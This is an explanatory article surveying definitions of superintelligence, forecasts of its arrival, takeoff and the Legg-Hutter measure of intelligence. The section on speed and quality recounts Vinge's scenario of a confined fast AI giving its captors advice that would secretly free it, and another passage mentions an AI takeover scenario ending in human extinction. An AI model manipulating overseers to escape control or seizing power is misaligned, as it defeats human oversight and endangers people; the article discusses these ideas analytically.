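# Definitions of superintelligence and the public debate over when it will arrive

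## What is the debate about superintelligence, and why does the word cause trouble?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about when anyone will build it, how suddenly it would change things and how much energy it would need. Much of the public debate consists of short statements such as "superintelligence will arrive by 2028". As it stands, this statement is neither true nor false, because it doesn't specify whom the system has to surpass, at which tasks and by how much, or whether "arrive" means that somebody has built the system or that people widely use it.

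At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be no more than about two years off, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He also said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. This second claim is about all machines combined, and it could come true without any single machine that outthinks a good engineer. Deepali's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026), a news report on the speech, applied the date from the second claim to the first in its headline. Two years from the speech does fall in 2028, and "could" keeps some of Altman's caution. But a reader cannot tell from the headline what would have to exist in 2028 for him to have been right.

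Other speakers specify which humans they mean, but they choose different groups. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that the entrepreneur Elon Musk expected a system more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and one more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030. Musk's two forecasts are five years apart and differ only in their comparison class, meaning the humans a system must surpass.

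The choice of tasks matters as much. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long report from the same company, does not count it as superintelligent because it excels in only one domain. A definition could cover any range of tasks between one board game and everything people do, so forecasts can vary widely. They depend a good deal on whether physical work such as nursing or plumbing is included.

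Definitions also differ on how far superintelligence must surpass humans. The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) explains the word as 1000 times more capable than humans, though it is not obvious what would be measured. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, by which he means AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

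The word "arrive" is also ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, separates three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when firms build it into widely used products; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the delays will be as long for AI.

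Suppose that in December 2028 a company has a system on its own servers that outperforms the best specialists in mathematics, programming and chemistry, but manages people rather badly and has no customers. Someone who took the forecast to be about scientific ability will say it came true, while someone who expected the system to be better at everything and in use throughout the economy will say it failed, even if they agree on all the facts. A similar dispute arose in 2023, when Microsoft researchers declared that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, showed "sparks" of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

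Recent progress has made the debate urgent. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, weeks after an AI solved another of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. In the same month METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded after three months inside Anthropic that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because its staff use AI to do the research.

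### The basic concepts

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that roughly matches a human across most cognitive tasks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers felt that projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field too far. She adds that common definitions stopped including physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean AI that can do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

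"Roughly matches a human" leaves out the same details as the sentence about 2028. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a campaigning text against building such systems, criticizes the phrase "human-level AI" for not specifying which humans or which capabilities. Genewein and colleagues choose the median human and most cognitive tasks as their standard, and they note that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many of those tasks.

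Until a narrower definition is needed, *superintelligence* here means intelligence far above that level. The statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence" with a 2014 book. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes the literature for often using AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably.

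A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, but people also use the word for the time left before several different events. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six in *Quickly, There's No Time*: the development of a system with particular abilities, some impact in the physical world, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, AI's takeover of AI research, its visible takeover of everything else, and the death of every human. Someone with "short timelines" may expect any of these soon.

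*Takeoff* is the passage from one stated level of capability or impact to a much higher one. People ask whether it will take months or decades, and the answer depends on which levels they choose as the start and end. Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" without specifying either level.

The fear or hope of a very fast takeoff rests mostly on the idea of an *intelligence explosion*. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpasses humans at intellectual work could design a better machine than its makers could, and that machine could design one better still. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, describes it as AI building the next generation of AI without the detour through the brains of human researchers.

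Whether the loop explodes depends on how the growth rate changes. If capability grows at a constant rate and doubles in a year, it doubles again every year after that, which is exponential growth. If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to capability, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, so that in theory infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the point where capability becomes infinite is what is popularly called the "singularity". Genewein and colleagues take the possibility seriously but expect frictions to slow growth long before that point, though nobody knows when, because training runs and experiments need time, energy and money even when no human takes part.

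*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly factors: hardware gives about 1.5 times more computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms reach the same performance with about a third of the computing. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to ten. At that rate, effective compute would multiply by ten billion in a decade. The figure is uncertain, and they also cite an estimate of six for the algorithmic factor, which would raise the product to 22.5.

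Effective compute measures an input to AI development, and its growth alone doesn't determine how fast ability grows. If each equal step in ability requires ten times more effective compute than the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute produces one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues leave open which of these relationships, or something between them, will hold.

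*Jaggedness* is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities, which are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Part of this is an old observation. Moravec's paradox, from 1988, is that what humans find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse. Mathematics in 2026 is a newer example. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who grants that AI is starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. Patel replies that the systems solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway. Helen Toner argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that we should expect the extreme unevenness to persist.

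The word "superintelligence" causes trouble in large part because AI improves unevenly, so a system may pass one reasonable test of superintelligence years before another. If AI improved evenly, it would pass all of them at about the same time, and the choice of test would hardly matter.

### Who takes part

The heads of AI laboratories make the most widely reported statements about superintelligence. After reading the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate definitions that fit their own plans and accounts of the risks.

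Forecasters have the strongest reason to be exact, because they want to find out later whether they were right. In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, now prefers named milestones. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Another is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of reaching this second milestone before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

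This precision is easily lost in summary. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports the milestone and the range correctly but then writes, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." This turns a chance of around one half into a prediction and replaces the milestone with the looser word "superintelligence". Tadepalli's own objection does not depend on the word, so no choice of definition would settle it. He points out that an AI that automates AI research might still be held up elsewhere, for example by the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, and that METR's evidence from Anthropic has no bearing on this.

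Some academic sceptics doubt that there is anything to forecast. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American in 2024 that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and that AGI is little more than a good marketing slogan. She argues that strength in one cognitive ability can weaken another. Young children, for example, plan badly because they learn fast and flexibly. This is a problem for any definition that treats intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could have more of, but less of a problem for definitions that compare performance on a list of tasks.

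Campaigners need the word to name what they want to stop, and they tend to set a high threshold for it. *Keep the Future Human* warns of systems that could supplant companies, nations or civilisation as a whole. For politicians, who have to write rules, the definition has practical consequences. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had. The US executive branch complicated matters further in September 2026 by adopting "Super Intelligence" as its name for everything the law calls artificial intelligence.

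Journalists report this debate to the public, usually in the space of a headline. John Croxton wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), on the defence news site Defense One, that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Gizmodo wrote of "superintelligence or AGI" as though the two were the same.

### When, how fast, and at what energy cost

The word causes the most trouble for three questions, including when superintelligence will arrive and how fast the takeoff will be. Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions explain some of the disagreement about when, but not all of it, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different dates. Disagreement about how fast has two possible sources of confusion, because people can mean different things by both the start and the end of a takeoff.

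Energy gets less attention, though figures for it may vary the most. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a figure for one copy and a figure for the whole collective could differ a millionfold, even though both describe a "superintelligence". The figures also depend on whether the ability in question stays fixed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1000 in ten years. Over the same decade, building larger systems to make them more capable would increase total demand for computing and energy.

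## How has superintelligence been defined?

The oldest definition still in use comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition compares the machine with individual people, including the best in each field, so it would have to play chess far better than the best player and write far better novels than the best novelist. A program that excels only at chess would not qualify. Good did not specify how fast the machine thinks or whether it acts without instructions.

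Good argued that a machine this broad could also design machines better than people can, leading to an intelligence explosion. But a machine that designed AI better than any engineer and wrote bad novels would set off the same process without being ultraintelligent, so an intelligence explosion could begin before superintelligence in Good's sense exists. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. That condition is separate from the definition and is easily omitted. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge included it when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), while the philosopher David Chalmers ended his quotation just before it in *The Singularity* (2010).

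Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills among these fields, along with wisdom and creativity in science. A system that beats the best specialists in mathematics, programming and chemistry but manages people badly therefore doesn't qualify. "Practically every" is a little more lenient than Good's "all", since one or two weak fields would not matter. Bostrom left open whether the intellect is conscious and whether it runs on, for example, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. His *FAQ*, posted to a mailing list in August 1998, adds a human brain with extra circuitry. A surgically enhanced person could therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's, which requires a machine.

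Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains two further wordings. In the first, a superintelligence greatly exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In the second, superintelligences outperform "the best current human minds" by a wide margin across "many very general cognitive domains". A system that beat every expert at science, engineering and strategy but was mediocre at comedy and diplomacy might satisfy the second wording but not the first. *Danger Ahead With AI* (Wilks, 2019) points out that Bostrom conceded the second wording is vague. Wilks, a computer scientist, also complained that Bostrom declared such systems dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of AI's methods. Bostrom's definition doesn't depend on any particular technology, so it has remained in use as technologies changed, but it also lets people discuss superintelligence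 at length without explaining how anyone would build it.

Chalmers wanted terms precise enough for a formal argument, so he distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argued that AI will exist, that it will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++.

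Chalmers's comparison with a mouse specifies how far AI++ must exceed human intelligence, whereas Good and Bostrom described the margin only with adverbs. But comparing the sizes of two gaps requires a scale that measures distances between levels of intelligence. Chalmers acknowledged that some might deny such a scale exists, and assumed one for the sake of argument. Gopnik's objection to the idea of general intelligence is therefore a bigger problem for AI++ than for Good's definition. Chalmers also stipulated that only behaviour counts, so a machine with superintelligent outputs qualifies whether or not it is conscious.

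Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, classify AI systems by how well they perform and by whether their abilities are narrow or general. They measure performance by the share of people a system outperforms, not by how far it outperforms them. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's list of the levels, an "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system, at Level 5, outperforms all humans. *Levels of AGI* uses the name "artificial superintelligence" only for a general system at Level 5. The protein-folding program AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish are superhuman but narrow, so they do not qualify. According to the version of the table reproduced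 in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), nobody has yet built artificial superintelligence.

Level 5 doesn't require a system to outperform humans by any particular margin. A system slightly better than the best human at everything would be artificial superintelligence for Morris and colleagues but only AI+ for Chalmers. A percentile scale has nothing above 100, so a system slightly better than the best chemist gets the same rank as one that is as far beyond the best chemist as the chemist is beyond a mouse.

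### Speed, numbers and quality

Vinge called a mind that is much faster than a human's but otherwise equivalent "weakly superhuman". He argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined. Suppose you were locked in your house with limited access to data, and your captors thought a million times more slowly than you. In one week of their time, you would have about 19,000 years to think of advice for them that would incidentally set you free.

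"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster human mind, though Vinge admitted that it is hard to specify what. He asked whether a thousand years of life for a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. If it wouldn't, then running a human mind faster would not produce every insight that a better mind could have. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind. He expected strongly superhuman entities to communicate at bandwidths far higher than speech, and to copy and merge parts of themselves to suit the problem. They need not be pure machines, since his routes to superhuman intelligence included computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

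Vinge calls fast thinking a weak form of superintelligence, but Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed, with no other relevant change, is not a gain in intelligence. Both would agree that the confined thinker might escape, and they could agree on every other fact about it.

Bostrom's 2014 book accommodates both views by describing three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes, quotes his example of a brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a human brain) that runs at ten thousand times human speed and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of uninterrupted thought, so the figure is reasonable.

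According to *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, speed superintelligence would arguably already include chatbots that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate, since they work far faster than people. The objection has some force against Bostrom's looser phrase, "an intellect that is just like a human mind but faster". It has less force against his requirement that the system can do *all* that a human intellect can do, because a chatbot with serious gaps doesn't meet that requirement at any speed.

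A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", in the wording that EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes from the book. This definition uses a different comparison class. Companies and research communities are presumably cognitive systems too, so a collective has to outperform them as well as the best individual.

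In 1998 Bostrom explicitly denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, you cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 definition of collective superintelligence also excludes today's organisations, but it does so by requiring a collective to be vastly better than what already exists.

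A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent, according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, which paraphrases Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. It need not be better or faster at what people already do. The concept resembles Vinge's strong superhumanity.

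*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on this chapter of the book, compares making one mind faster with adding more minds, using the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person who thinks and acts ten times faster finds it ten times sooner. Ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one, unless they have a clever way of dividing the work. Collectives also lose time communicating. The post concludes that a fast mind can do nearly anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. A possible exception is that a collective can combine different kinds of knowledge, although a single fast mind could also vary its approach over time.

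Readers of the post disagreed about how much extra minds help. One said he had counted significant advances in science and technology and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, which he blamed on poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said that many people could do the first experiments but each later one was far harder. The first reader did not include the data behind his count, and both explanations fit it. Under either explanation, a thousand times as many experts would make far fewer than a thousand times as many discoveries.

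Bostrom distinguishes what each form of superintelligence can do itself, its "direct reach", from what it can eventually do by creating the other forms, its "indirect reach". He thinks all three have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually lead to the others. If he is right, choosing one form as the definition changes the forecast date by no more than the time the first form to arrive needs to produce the chosen one, which could still be years.

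### Surpassing groups of people

Bostrom requires a collective superintelligence to outperform organisations. Several other definitions require this of every superintelligence, so outperforming the best individual human is not enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, defined superintelligence in *Superintelligent*, a 2016 encyclopedia entry. He calls a system "weakly superhuman" in a domain if it beats everyone most of the time and most people all of the time. It is "strongly superhuman" if it beats everyone by a significant margin, and "optimal" if nothing could do better. He defines a superintelligence as a system that is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain.

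The clause about optimal play deals with a small problem in Good's definition. Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can far surpass a clever child at the game. Read literally, Good's requirement that a machine far surpass humans at "all" intellectual activities would therefore exclude every possible machine. Under Yudkowsky's definition, a superintelligence only has to play such a game perfectly.

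He also compares its judgement with that of "every human and human group". A superintelligence may not know the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but nobody should be able to predict that its estimate will be ten per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light. It would already have taken that into account. Similarly, if a person can see a strategy that would serve the system's goals better than the one we expect it to follow, our expectation is probably wrong. Outsiders can therefore disprove a claim of superintelligence, because one predictable, repeated mistake is evidence against it.

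In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the book's website, defines two of their terms. "Superhuman AI" is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, though top humans may still win at a few tasks. "Superintelligent AI" vastly outstrips human intelligence, and no person or real-world group can compete with it in any practically important domain. Yudkowsky and Soares call these definitions rough and mostly use the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters in the book's AI takeover scenario, where the AIs begin only slightly smarter than people. They write that full superintelligence is "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction.

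Some people accept rough definitions of superintelligence partly because of how chess went. Nobody can name the day computers began to play at human level, but by the time they could easily beat the world champion, that day had clearly passed. Similarly, a rough definition is easier to apply when a system is far ahead of humans, because it no longer matters exactly which humans or which tasks the definition refers to. But it can't settle the question while the lead is small, which is when people argue most.

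In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre applies the comparison with groups to AGI, a level below superintelligence. The chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, learns new skills and transfers its abilities to new domains. He notes that no human has this kind of intelligence, and that large groups of top experts would have it only if combined. He suggests picturing the ten most knowledgeable and competent people you know of, combined into one person who speaks a hundred languages and never tires.

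Aguirre places superintelligence beyond full AGI. He defines it as AI that far surpasses human capabilities across all domains and outperforms "collective human expertise", whether in generality, quality, speed or some other measure. As a "bare baseline", he imagines many AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed, have enormous memories and coordinate extremely well. Dealing with them would be more like negotiating with a more advanced civilisation than talking to another mind.

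Patel uses "superintelligence" to mean something close to what Aguirre calls "full AGI". A reader who applied Aguirre's definition of superintelligence to Patel's forecast for 2030 would therefore think Patel far more radical than he is.

Genewein and colleagues give the most detailed picture of the group a superintelligence has to beat. They require a system to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They judge a collective by the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from all humanity could achieve, through either its best member or a team of ideal size. Their example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology, textbooks and other cultural tools of 2010. A superintelligence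 must at least outperform such a group reliably and in less time, perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 30,000 experts, the system would have to improve on 300,000 years of expert work within one year. Genewein and colleagues do not want an exact threshold, because they think of intelligence as a continuum, along the lines of the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical average of performance over all computable tasks.

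Genewein and colleagues chose 2010 because better tools make people more capable, so any threshold relative to humans keeps rising. Vinge had seen this in 1993, when he guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get full marks on any written intelligence test. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that their imagined group of experts could not do this in ten years, and nobody in the real world did it between 2010 and 2020. The drawback of a fixed date is that a system could outperform the imagined experts and still do worse than a company in 2026 with good tools, including AI that did not exist in 2010.

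The factor of ten cannot apply to every task. Genewein and colleagues say that any superintelligence would be limited by experiments that cannot be simulated precisely enough, because the physical world runs in real time. If a drug trial has to follow patients for ten years, faster thinking may improve its design but will not shorten it to one year. Their speed requirement makes most sense for problems where thinking takes up most of the time.

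They also considered a definition based on "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They rejected this partly because it sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities for a long time. The idea could also mislead people into thinking that humans would be obsolete. Even if people could add no thinking of their own to a powerful superintelligence, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile.

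### Where the definitions differ

The table sets these definitions side by side. A dash means that the definition leaves the point open.

| Definition | Comparison class | Breadth | Margin | Speed | One or many | Autonomy | Ability or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any single person | All intellectual activities | "Far" | – | One machine | – | Ability |
| Vinge, weak | A human mind | Same as a human | Speed only | Much faster | One mind | – | Ability |
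| Vinge, strong | Human minds | – | "Profound" difference | More than speed | Minds that can copy and merge | – | Ability |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | – | One intellect, perhaps on many machines | – | Ability |
| Bostrom 2014, speed form | A human intellect | All a human intellect can do | Speed only | Much faster | One system | – | Ability |
| Bostrom 2014, collective form | Any current cognitive system | Many very general domains | "Vastly" | – | Many intellects | – | Ability |
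| Bostrom 2014, quality form | Human minds | Includes tasks people cannot do | Large difference in kind | At least human | One system | – | Ability |
| Chalmers, AI++ | Most intelligent human | One overall measure | Human-to-mouse gap | Does not count | – | – | Ability, shown in behaviour |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5, general | Every human | Wide range of cognitive tasks | Any | – | – | Treated separately | Ability |
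| Yudkowsky, 2016 | Every human and human group | All cognitive domains | Significant, or optimal play | – | – | Usually implied | Ability |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Individuals and real-world groups | Every practically important domain | Humans cannot compete | – | – | – | Partly effect |
| Aguirre | Collective human expertise | All domains | "Far" | One way to win; 100 times in his baseline | Many in his baseline | Already required for full AGI | Ability |
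| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks | Reliably better | About 10 times or more | Either | – | Ability |

Most definitions describe the margin by which superintelligence must exceed humans in words rather than numbers. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is a rare paper that tries to give a number. It grades AI systems on a scale where level AAI-5 is superintelligence. For each family of tasks, it divides the system's average lead over a group of human experts by the standard error, a measure of how much that average might be off by chance. A result of about two or more counts as superhuman. To reach AAI-5, the system must also keep improving itself at an accelerating rate and score near the maximum on measures of coordination and physical embodiment, which Good and Bostrom never mentioned.

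However, the number does not measure the size of the lead. Suppose the system's lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the average lead is 10 divided by the square root of 100, or 1 point, so an average lead of 2 points is enough. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error drops to 0.1 points, and a lead of 0.2 points is enough. Adding tasks can turn a trivial lead into a "superhuman" one. A significance test can establish that the lead is real, but "far surpass" also requires it to be large.

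Definitions differ on whether superintelligence requires autonomy. Bostrom's 1998 definition does not exclude a machine that answers any question better than any expert but does nothing until somebody asks. Aguirre would not even call that machine full AGI, because his definition of full AGI requires a system to perform tasks "autonomously", without help or oversight. For Yudkowsky, "superintelligence" usually implies the properties of an advanced agent, and his point about plans only makes sense for a system that has goals. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of how people deploy a system and rate its capability separately.

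"Levels of AGI" also advises focusing on potential rather than deployment, so a system that never leaves a company's servers can reach Level 5. Most of the other definitions likewise describe what a system can do, not the effects of using it. Vinge gives the effect a separate name, the "Singularity", which is the point where superhuman intelligence causes our models of the future to stop working.

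Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to defining superintelligence by its effect, because whether people are "completely unable to compete" depends partly on how well they organise and how much of the hardware they control. The same software might leave people in one society unable to compete, but not people in another.

### A million copies of the best expert

Suppose a company builds a system exactly as good as the best living expert in every cognitive field, from number theory to negotiation, and runs a million copies of it. Each copy thinks at human speed, learns new skills as well as the experts do, works without supervision, and coordinates well with the others.

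A single copy is superintelligent by Patel's definition, but by Aguirre's it is full AGI and not superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues write that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks is arguably "a form of artificial superintelligence" that lies between what they call AGI and ASI. A single copy doesn't meet Bostrom's 1998 standard, which requires a system to be much smarter than the best human brains, because it only equals them.

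Whether the copy reaches Level 5 depends on how we compare it with humans. It beats every chemist except the best one, whom it ties, and the same is true in every other field. If it has to outperform 100 per cent of humans in each field, it stays at Level 4. But if we compare it with each person across all fields, it outperforms everyone, because nobody is the best at everything. Good's "any man however clever" is ambiguous in the same way, although his requirement that the machine "far" surpass people would still be a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares compare combined performance across a wide range of tasks, so for them one copy is superhuman, though not yet superintelligent. It is probably also AI+ for Chalmers, if his measure of intelligence gives enough weight to breadth.

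The other 999,999 copies make no difference under definitions that concern the quality of one mind. No copy can think a thought beyond the best expert, so the million copies are not a quality superintelligence. They aren't weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense either, since none has been sped up, and they become strongly superhuman only if they can also merge and share their thoughts directly. They are AI++ only if the whole population counts as a single mind and that mind is as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse. Chalmers mentions a growing population of artificial researchers only in a footnote, as a "population explosion" that he distinguishes from an intelligence explosion.

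Bostrom's collective form fits the million copies much better, because they are smaller intellects that together cover every cognitive field. They also have far more top-level expertise than any existing organisation, since they include a million equals of humanity's best expert in each field. On problems that divide into parts, they would very probably "vastly outstrip" everything that exists today. His 1998 definition is harder to apply. He excluded the scientific community partly because you can't have a conversation with it, but any copy could speak for the million. His other reason, that a community is not an intellect, might still exclude the copies, and he gave no test for when many minds count as one intellect.

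A million coordinated AI copies, each as capable as a top human expert, would fit one of Aguirre's two descriptions of superintelligence but not the other. Together they would plausibly outperform collective human expertise, which would make them a superintelligence under the first. But in his baseline, each AGI is much more capable than the top human expert and runs at 100 times human speed, and these copies meet neither condition. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, whether the copies qualify depends on whether armies, governments and large companies could still compete with them in some practically important domain. Early on, these institutions probably could, at least where success depends on factories, territory or legal authority.

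The standard of Genewein and colleagues requires a tenfold gain in speed, which allows one year for work that takes their experts a decade. If there are 30,000 experts, they put in 300,000 years of work over the decade, and a million copies would put in as much in less than four months. The copies therefore meet the standard on work that divides neatly, such as searching through chemical compounds. But if a proof needs ten years of thought in which each idea depends on the one before, a million mathematicians will not finish it in one year. Copies that never sleep could work about 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 in a full-time job, but this would make them only a little over four times as fast. Because the standard covers virtually all tasks, the million copies probably fail it, and how badly they fail depends on how much intellectual work must be done in sequence.

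The million copies might nevertheless satisfy the "human obsolescence" definition, which Genewein and colleagues expected to be harder to meet. Adding 30,000 human experts would enlarge the workforce by three per cent, and none of them would be better than a copy at anything. They would barely change the workforce's performance unless they contributed a variety of approaches that identical copies lack.

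If the company now made each copy one per cent better than the best expert in every field, the copies would reach Level 5 on either reading, and little else would change. If it instead ran them at 100 times human speed, each copy would be weakly superhuman by Vinge's definition and a speed superintelligence by Bostrom's. Together, the million copies would also meet the standard of Genewein and colleagues wherever thinking is the bottleneck. By Chalmers's definition, the faster copies would be as intelligent as before.

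## Can superintelligence be measured?

If people could measure intelligence the way they measure temperature, superintelligence could be defined as a point on the scale, and most questions about the million copies would have numerical answers. The most thorough attempt at such a scale is the Legg-Hutter score. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter condensed informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that phrase into a formula. Both men also coauthored the paper by Genewein and colleagues, which places AGI and superintelligence on the same scale but gives no numbers.

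### The Legg-Hutter score

In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter argue that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern.

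The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for all environments that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. The total may never exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", a basic all-purpose computer that we choose in advance.
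- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

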